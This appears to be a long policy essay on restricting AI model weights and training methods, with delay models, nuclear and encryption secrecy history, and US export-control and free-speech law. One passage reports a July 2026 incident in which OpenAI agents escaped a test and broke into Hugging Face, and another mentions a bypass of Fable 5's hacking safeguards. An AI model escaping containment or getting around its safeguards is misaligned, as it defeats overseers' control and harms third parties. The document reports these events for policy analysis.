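| Opportunists with no substitute | About 0 | Very long | About 0% | Nearly 1 |

On these numbers, withholding the weights delays opportunists most, then defenders, then spies. Opportunists would misuse a model if it were free and easy to get, but would never steal or train one. Spies are delayed less than defenders because they have more ways to get a substitute.

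Commey chose the rates as illustrations, without data. The result also depends on a small difference. His baseline makes the model slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), and release adds almost the same amount for each, 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, release adds more for adversaries.

The opportunists can decide the matter. Suppose that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in the defenders' hands as it causes in the adversaries'. The defenders' advantage from release is then 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. Release does more harm than good as soon as a unit in the opportunists' hands causes more than 11% as much harm as a unit in the adversaries'. (This leaves out the ordinary benefits of an open model and the cost of being unable to withdraw it, which Commey includes in his full comparison.)

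Commey also ran that comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. The share for permanent control rose to 32% when he widened the range of assumptions and fell to 8% when he narrowed it.

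The model's least realistic assumption is that each group finds its substitute independently. Spies, defenders and opportunists all get access to open weights on the same day, when a company such as Z.ai or DeepSeek publishes them. Suppose an adequate open model arrives after six months on average, as the measured lags suggest, or at a rate of 2 a year. The chance that it has not arrived is then 61% after three months and 14% after a year. Even for opportunists, the laboratory's own release after a year would add just 0.14 of a unit. Withholding the weights would have most of its effect in the first few months, and what people do in those months matters more than which group has the higher rate.

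### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic tried to use those months when it kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release. It gave the model to selected organisations for defensive security work, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model.

Commey has a formula for the chance that such a head start works, meaning that a defender finishes its repairs before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release:

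chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put the model to use, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. His baseline μ of 2.5 means a defender needs about five months on average. With λ at 0.95, a one-year head start works 70% of the time and a four-month one about half the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start works 11% of the time. These rates are illustrative too, but the formula shows why a longer head start does little for organisations that are slow to install repairs.

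OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. A company can restrict abilities by user in this way only if it hosts the model, because anyone who has the weights can try to remove the refusals.

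Refusals also hinder defenders who are not on the list. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of the attackers with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. The team then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey points out that this was one incident without a controlled comparison. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested open model in reserve.

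The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports two opposite lessons from the episode. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, answers that criminals change their tactics within a week, too fast for a hospital to keep up. The Firefox result supports Papadatos, because an attack could still come first even though the repair already existed. But Hugging Face could not have used a hosted model that refused to help, so a policy of withholding all weights would need another way to serve such defenders.

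### Chinese developers begin to withhold

All these delays depend on how long Chinese companies keep publishing their best weights, and some became more careful in November 2026. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model private. Z.ai had already reviewed GLM-5.3 in the summer and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. The companies acted after the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

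Private weights stay under Alibaba's control until somebody steals or publishes them, whereas a developer that releases a weakened model has to rely on nobody restoring what it removed. Leaving dangerous material out of the training text works better than teaching a model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data, and the model still lacked most of that knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Hacking is harder to filter out because it uses the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Xiaojian Li, the founder of a Chinese AI safety firm, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but not perfect.

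If the other leading Chinese companies follow Alibaba, the public may wait longer than half a year for the next advance in hacking ability. But one company that wants users badly enough could end the wait. The new caution also doesn't affect weights that are already public. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If they ran it on their own machines, DeepSeek cannot stop them.

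## What happened when governments tried to restrict published science before?

Physicists once withheld results, much as Alibaba now withholds its best model weights, and they too began after the basic discovery had been published. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported in January 1939 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission, and physicists published about a hundred papers on it within a year. In February 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues not to publish work on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway.

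In 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send him papers on uranium before printing them. Authors who held a paper back still got the credit, because the journal recorded when it had arrived and printed it after the war. No law required this. It worked because few people did such research and most of them feared a German bomb. Even so, outsiders could notice the silence. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, saw in 1942 that the leading American names had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. (Soviet spies had already reported on the Allied work, so his letter may have changed little.)

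### What the government classified

The American government gave up some of the secrecy itself. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Army released a long report by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the physics of fission and the general methods of producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. It left out the bomb's design and most of the engineering. The Army's reviewers would release a fact if, for instance, competent scientists already knew it or a small group in a college laboratory could discover it within a year. Soviet publishers soon printed about 30,000 copies in Russian.

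Congress was stricter in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was created. The 1954 version applies to "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of fissile material and on its use for energy, except what the government has declassified. The lawyer James Goodale wrote in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) that the government claimed it did not have to show that any official had classified the information or that anybody had leaked it. By that reasoning, even an idea that a private citizen came up with independently could be secret. This is the closest American law has come to the classified physics in Andreessen's story.

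But the law covered weapons, fissile material and reactors, and did not restrict most of physics. Universities went on teaching quantum mechanics, relativity and nuclear physics, including fission. The government released much of its reactor research in the mid-1950s. A few whole subjects did disappear from the journals, though work on them continued in government laboratories and most of them later returned. The United States kept its work on controlled fusion, a possible source of power, secret from 1951 until 1958, and parts of laser fusion until the early 1990s. So an official who said the government had once classified areas of physics would have been right about some applied subjects.

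Horowitz's claim that nuclear secrecy achieved nothing is harder to test. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, and copied the American design, which the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. If so, better secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by about that long. But Soviet scientists had a description of the American bomb in 1945 and still needed four years, because the country had to find uranium and build a reactor and processing plants.

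### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection came from keeping nuclear weapon designs secret. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because people worried at the time that the first four nuclear powers would be followed by a fifth, a sixth and eventually an "Nth".

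None of the three had worked on weapons. According to the laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, edited by Frank (1967), Selden had taken a university course before the experiment that dealt briefly with fission and reactors. Its teacher was a physicist who had been at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory. Dobson had seen a model of a chain reaction made from mousetraps and ping-pong balls.

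The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory for computing, but they could not discuss the work with its weapons designers. All questions and answers went through a committee in writing, because a surprised expression might have given something away. The committee also acted as the support staff of an imaginary country, who would have carried out the experiments. Whatever the physicists worked out was secret under the Atomic Energy Act, so they needed security clearances to write down their own ideas.

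The physicists still picked up hints from the laboratory's secrecy. When a secretary hurried round collecting seminar notices that had gone out before anyone declassified them, they concluded that the material named in the notices must be important.

The laboratory had expected the project to take a year. The physicists had a complete first design by December 1965 and submitted the final one a year later. They worked part-time for much of this period, for a total of about three person-years. They chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and believed they could have finished the other much sooner. Eby and Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, remarked that a government might care more about quick results. A country in a hurry might therefore need less time than the physicists took.

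Nobody built the weapon, so Livermore's experts judged the design by calculation in April 1967, in what they called a hypothetical test. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, James Frank told the designers that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. But Eby and Germain thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted, and their critique noted that calculations with the laboratory's own programs disagreed with some of the team's numbers. Censors have removed the report's main conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell how Livermore reconciled these judgements.

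The experiment also skipped most of the work of making a bomb. Under its rules, the physicists assumed that any material could be made into any shape, so they never had to obtain the fissile material or manufacture parts. An appendix to Frank's report identifies plutonium as the main expense. A plant to produce it would have cost around $60 million at the time, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and a staff of several hundred.

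Frank also doubted that any three physicists could have done as well. Livermore selected its researchers strictly, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had two advantages over the people at Los Alamos. They could read twenty years of published work on explosives and reactors, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. DeepSeek likewise knew that its goal was possible when it set out to match o1.

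### Why a design is not a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designers of nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge. They concluded that if all designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and people who wanted them again would have to redo much of the inventing, even with the old documents.

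Experts can badly misjudge how hard it is to design a nuclear weapon. According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the fissile material was ready. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

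The Nth Country Experiment mostly concerns a different stage of bomb-making from MacKenzie and Spinardi's work, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Three clever newcomers could produce a promising design on paper, but they had no chance to discover which parts would crack, arrive late or fail to fit. Frank took a view close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's when he briefed officials on the results. He recalled the post-war belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper, and said most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding.

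The effects of missing skill and missing material are difficult to separate. Some two dozen scientists from the British side had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Britain still took longer to build a bomb than that laboratory had, deciding to make one in January 1947 and testing it in October 1952. But Britain also had to build reactors to make plutonium, which would have taken years whatever its scientists remembered. Libya is a clearer case. It bought parts for enriching uranium and documents describing a weapon from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. When it gave up its programme in 2003, it had neither a working enrichment plant nor a bomb.

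The National Security Archive considers access to fissile material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Making it requires large, expensive plants, and international inspectors track it in most countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. Controls on material are only part of the reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection or decided they didn't want one. Still, design secrecy alone cannot explain the low number if three newcomers could get as far as they did.

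### The *Progressive* case

The rule that weapons information is born secret came before a court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, had commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the Department of Energy a draft to fact-check. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine decided to publish, the government sued.

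In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren temporarily blocked publication of the disputed passages on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He believed it was the first such order in American history. The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The government answered that much of it was not, and that even public facts could become dangerous when someone selected and combined them.

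Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by providing "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He didn't think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes an advanced industry and a team of skilled scientists. He noted that in the late 1930s a French team had left a basic feature of chain reactions out of its equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. DeepSeek similarly helped its readers avoid blind alleys when it listed the methods that had failed to produce a reasoning model.

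The order became pointless within six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, set out the same ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. On Saturday 15 September, a court barred Berkeley's student newspaper from printing it. The next day a newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, published the letter, and on Monday the government dropped its cases. A Justice Department spokesman confirmed the letter's importance by saying that Hansen had revealed the three "critical concepts" the government was trying to protect, according to the Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979).

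*The Progressive* printed Morland's article that autumn. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, the magazine's editor put the legal costs by then at $150,000 and called the effect on its finances catastrophic. The government prosecuted nobody. Because it dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, no higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule can stop a magazine from publishing what its writer worked out for himself.

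In 1979, Warren counted five countries with the hydrogen bomb. Since then only India and North Korea have claimed to test one, in 1998 and 2017, and many experts doubt India's claim. The 1979 publications evidently didn't start a rush to build the bomb, as one would expect if industrial capacity was the main obstacle. But nobody can rule out that they saved some country a few months.

### Encryption as a weapon

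Encryption turns a readable message into one that only somebody with the right key can read. Governments largely kept the subject to themselves until the 1970s. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at a British intelligence agency invented public-key encryption, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. They kept their work secret, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, published the idea independently in 1976. Three researchers at MIT announced a practical method in 1977, about four years after the British had found the same one.

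American law classed encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence from the State Department. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the department whether he could publish an encryption method called Snuffle, which he had described in a mathematical paper, a computer program and plain English instructions. According to Judge Fletcher (1999) in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, the department told him he needed a licence for all three. In 1995, after he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the program and the instructions.

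President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996. The department's rules exempted printed programs but covered the same programs on a disk or a website. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, learned that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the electronic version. In 1997, supporters of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email, used the exemption for print. They published its source code (the text that programmers write) as a set of books, sent them to Europe and scanned the pages to recreate the working program.

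The two lawsuits did not settle that code is speech, though people often cite them as if they had. In May 1999 a three-judge appeals panel ruled for Bernstein, two to one. Judge Fletcher wrote that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on publication because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no court could review their decisions. Judge Bright, who cast the second vote, added that source code also controls computers and to that extent does not have the same protection, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then changed its rules, and the appeals court sent the case back without a decision, so the 1999 opinion is not a precedent.

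Junger's case did leave a precedent. Writing for another appeals court in *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He added that national security can outweigh this protection. The court did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, and told the lower court to consider the new version of the rules. Its ruling binds federal courts in four states.

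The new rules of January 2000 ended most of the dispute. Anyone could post freely available source code online after notifying the government, and companies could export strong encryption in consumer products after a single review. The lawsuits contributed to the change, as did competition from foreign companies already selling strong encryption and pressure from American companies that wanted to sell it too.

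Before then, American companies had usually limited the keys in exported products to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser, using about 120 workstations. The American version used 128-bit keys and so had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible keys, far too many to search.

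For several years, the controls did keep strong encryption out of popular products that Americans sold abroad, though people who looked for it could get it elsewhere. That delayed ordinary users more than spies or competent criminals. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites fall back on the weak export-grade keys.

### AI beside the bomb and the cipher

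AI resembles nuclear weapons while somebody is training a model, and encryption once the weights are public. Four questions bring this out.

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption in the 1990s | Training a frontier model | Running released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scarce physical input? | Yes, fissile material | No, any computer will do | Yes, tens of thousands of advanced chips | Somewhat: from one home computer to 64 linked AI chips |
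| Can people copy the finished product? | No, every bomb needs its own material | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, if the weights get out | Yes, in hours |
| How much know-how does it take? | A great deal, much of it tacit | Little to use, much to design well | A great deal, some of it tacit | Little |
| How many already have it? | Nine states | Millions of users | A handful of companies | Anyone who has downloaded a copy |

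Chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. A group with the equations but no chips is like the Nth Country physicists, who had a bomb design but no plutonium. Chips are a weaker barrier, though, because companies sell them by the million for ordinary business, whereas nobody sells plutonium for bombs on the open market. Better methods also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, while the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb has not fallen in a comparable way.

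A larger difference is that a trained model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A thief who steals enough plutonium for one bomb has to steal more to make a second. Scarce chips limit only the first copy of a model, so a government that controlled chips as tightly as fissile material would still have to guard the weights.

The argument about uninvention also applies only to training models. If every frontier laboratory closed and its engineers found other work, much of the skill of running a large cluster might fade within a generation, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected of bomb designers' skills. But the weights already on people's disks would work as well as before, even for users who had never trained a model.

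Released weights are less portable than encryption programs were. PGP's source code fitted into a set of books, but DeepSeek-V3's weights would take more than 200 million pages to print at one character per byte and 3,000 characters a page. Nobody could retype them or work them out from a description, whereas the MIT researchers unknowingly reinvented the British encryption method. A government that acts before release therefore has something definite to protect. After release, it faces the same difficulty the Commerce Department had with encryption, except that it can still try to limit the chips used to run the largest models.

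Breit could arrange for research to be withheld in 1940 because he needed the agreement of only a few editors and a small circle of physicists, and the arrangement covered only what they had not yet published. The transformer is already published and widely known. The unpublished methods of the leading AI companies are closer to the 1940 case, since relatively few people know them. But those people work for competing companies in countries that distrust each other, and they have no common enemy like the one that led the physicists to keep quiet.

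## What can the law restrict once a method has been published?

In 1940, physicists withheld their uranium papers by agreement. Today an American company may need a licence to share a technical secret with foreigners, but export law mostly stops applying once the secret is public.

### What counts as published

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A company may therefore need a licence to email a design abroad as well as to ship a machine. Showing the design to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that employee's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

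Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes "published" technology and software, meaning that anyone can get them and pass them on. A book in a public library, a talk at an open conference and a file on a public website all qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exclusion still doesn't cover some encryption software, an exception left over from the rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged in court.

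Section 734.8 excludes fundamental research even before it is published. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, provided they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or national-security reasons. A professor can discuss an unfinished training method with a doctoral student from China if they are free to publish it and intend to. An engineer at OpenAI with the same idea cannot rely on this exclusion if the company keeps such methods secret.

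Anyone may teach the attention formula anywhere, because Vaswani and colleagues published it in 2017 and US export controls exclude published information. That exclusion would still cover the formula even if BIS, the bureau that runs the controls, put the transformer on its list of controlled items. BIS would have to rewrite the exclusion before it could restrict the formula, and it could not recall the textbooks that already contain it.

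An unpublished training method is "technology", so the regulations apply to it. But an item that isn't on BIS's control list needs a licence only for certain countries, users and purposes. The list has no entry specifically for methods of training language models, so a company can share one with most foreigners without a licence. BIS could add an entry, but the owner could then avoid the restriction by publishing the method, and it is doubtful that BIS could lawfully prevent that.

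The regulations can also cover closed weights. A company that copies them to a customer's server abroad transfers the model itself, and according to Harvard Law Review, even an employee's direct access to weights is probably a release of technology. The regulations do not cover open weights if anyone can download them and pass them on. Meta's first LLaMA release would not have qualified for this exclusion, because Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied.

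### The one rule written for weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration created an export-control entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set worldwide limits on chip exports. A developer would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's main training stage. Open weights were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. Each strong open release would therefore have exempted some closed models.

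No developer ever had to comply. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, complaining that it had "stifled American innovation". Entry 4E091, the only American export rule written for AI weights, stayed in the regulations unenforced for another year and a half. BIS formally removed it only on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explain, although many accounts date its end to the May 2025 announcement.

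### Eighteen days without Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, was meant for selected organisations. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against its use for hacking.

Amazon told the government that somebody had found a way around those safeguards. The administration maintains that Anthropic did not respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

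The government's letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen only a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The examples it reviewed were minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if this justified a recall, developers could hardly release anything new. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

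On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

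The administration also asked OpenAI that month to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed, apparently without an export order. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill may accept such a request even if no law requires it to.

### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. He gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

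Both grounds have weaknesses. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether the department had completed the consultation and public notice that the 2018 law requires before it identifies a new technology for control. They also asked whether open-weight models with the same abilities remained unrestricted. Section 744.22 names particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for applying the provision worldwide.

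The most serious objection is that Anthropic had not exported anything. Technology or source code has to be released to a foreigner to count as a deemed export. Someone who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract receives only a summary, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the company's servers. BIS wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the program, is not an export. Cloud companies have relied on this advice ever since.

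The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. If a rival can train a model on enough of Claude's answers, then providing those answers transfers some of the technology. Anthropic would find this awkward to deny, since it has accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude.

Harvard Law Review argues that a model's answer shouldn't count as a release of the model just because distillation is possible, and compares this to ordinary software. A computer converts source code into object code, which people can barely read. The regulations expressly leave object code out of deemed exports, even though an expert can, with a lot of effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it.

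The comparison covers only the part of the order that concerns foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an export like any other, so for users abroad the stronger argument is that they receive no code at all. The distillation argument is also too weak to support an order this broad. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it complained about, whereas an ordinary customer who sends a few dozen questions a day is not copying anything. The risk of distillation might justify limits on bulk use or on particular companies, but hardly a licence requirement for every foreigner.

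Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has suggested another theory, under which a single answer might itself be "technology" if it contains information needed to develop an item on the control list. The list already covers technology for developing certain intrusion software, for example, so a model that explained to a foreigner how to build such a program might be exporting controlled information. This theory fits the government's fears much more closely, and it avoids the question of release because the user plainly receives the answer. Most of Fable 5's answers, however, would need no licence under it. Lutnick did not rely on this theory. He required a licence for the models themselves and named no listed item that their answers would help anyone make.

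Another possible defence for Anthropic, which Harvard Law Review finds plausible, was that its widely used model counted as published. This seems weak, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but nobody could download it, and Mythos 5 was not open to the public at all. But if the government insisted that using a model amounts to receiving it, it would have to explain why a model offered to the general public did not count as published.

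The Treasury's sanctions powers may not have been a better basis. They come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the Treasury has used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress barred their use against "informational materials" such as books and films, and a user could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too.

Opinions on the order's legality differ more in tone than in substance. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called its legal authority "plausible" and the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review calls its legal basis novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein's larger complaint, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it.

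### The lawsuit and the missing statute

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law and other laws, and that the model and its answers were informational materials.

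Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law that courts ordinarily use to review government agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its order was unreasonable or poorly explained.

Legion's case has no reported ruling. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the company sued, and courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists. Legion could reply that Lutnick expressly kept the option of bringing it back. Unless a judge accepts that argument, no court will decide whether the order was lawful until the government issues another one.

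Congress could settle much of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill weakens the government's case, because BIS supported it and would have had little need to if it already had that power. WilmerHale reported that the bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. It lapses when this Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first.

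BIS has gone ahead anyway, and its November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also relies on a claim to control remote access. That claim has a firmer connection to existing law for the chips than for Fable 5, where only text crossed a border. The chips are physical goods on the control list, and BIS has long regulated what buyers do with such goods after export.

### Are weights speech?

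A rule against publishing weights would raise the question of whether the First Amendment covers them, which the June order mostly avoided. The appeals court in Junger's case held that the First Amendment covers source code, but lawyers disagree about weights.

Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 Lawfare article that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Courts protected source code because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas, but nobody reads weights that way. An expert who read the first million numbers in DeepSeek-V3 would learn next to nothing about how the model answers questions, and the people who trained it did not choose any of those numbers individually. On this view, publishing weights is more like handing out a machine than publishing an article.

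The opposing view is based on the rights of users. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects what AI models write, largely because users have a right to receive information and to use tools to express themselves. Their argument was about outputs, but it extends naturally to weights. A law that took away printing presses would restrict newspapers even though a press expresses nothing. People can't read weights, but that doesn't settle the question, since nobody can read the groove of a gramophone record either, and the music on it is still protected expression.

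The comparison with a music record answers the point about reading well, but it addresses the point about choice poorly because a musician decided what to play. Courts haven't settled whether even a model's outputs are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

A restriction on model weights could survive even if a court agreed that weights are speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld an order barring a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, regardless of the ideas it expressed, so the government only had to show that the order served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A licence requirement for weights that can help carry out cyberattacks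 might well pass that test.

The court's decision could depend, however, on which models are already public. If a Chinese company has published a model that is just as good at hacking, an American ban achieves little, and a judge may question whether so small a benefit justifies restricting speech. The government's case would be strongest during the few months when an American laboratory has an ability that no open model has.

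Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections. The usual model is a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship in Maryland, which held that a censor must decide quickly and that a court must be able to review a refusal promptly. Later cases also require definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker.

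The June order met none of these conditions. Lutnick sent it privately, gave no standard that Anthropic could meet and set no date for a decision, and the law limits what a court can review. That may have been lawful if hosted access is merely a service. The same procedure would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge if the government applied it to a researcher who wants to post weights online. Under Vagle's suggestion, the government would not have to win the argument about speech first. It would also slow the government down, which matters if a dangerous model is hours from release.

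### A ban on publishing methods

A law against publishing new training methods would fare much worse in court than a law against publishing weights. A paper with equations is speech under any legal theory, because people write it for other people to read. Courts also apply a heavy presumption against orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would damage national security.

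In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Stewart wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to block publication. Judge Warren thought an article about the hydrogen bomb met that standard and blocked it, but no higher court reviewed his order. The government would find it harder to meet the standard for a better training method, because a reader would have to obtain chips and data, train a model and then misuse it before anyone was harmed, which could take months or years. Stolen or published weights, by contrast, can be in use within a day.

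The threat in Andreessen's story to classify areas of mathematics faces another legal obstacle. President Obama's 2009 executive order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it bars them from classifying basic research with no clear connection to national security. A later president could change this order, but the First Amendment would still apply. Only the Atomic Energy Act goes further, and it covers nuclear information.

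The government has more power over unpublished methods. It can classify research it pays for. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, even if the inventor never worked for the government. AI companies can avoid such orders by not applying for patents on their best methods, and many prefer trade secrecy anyway.

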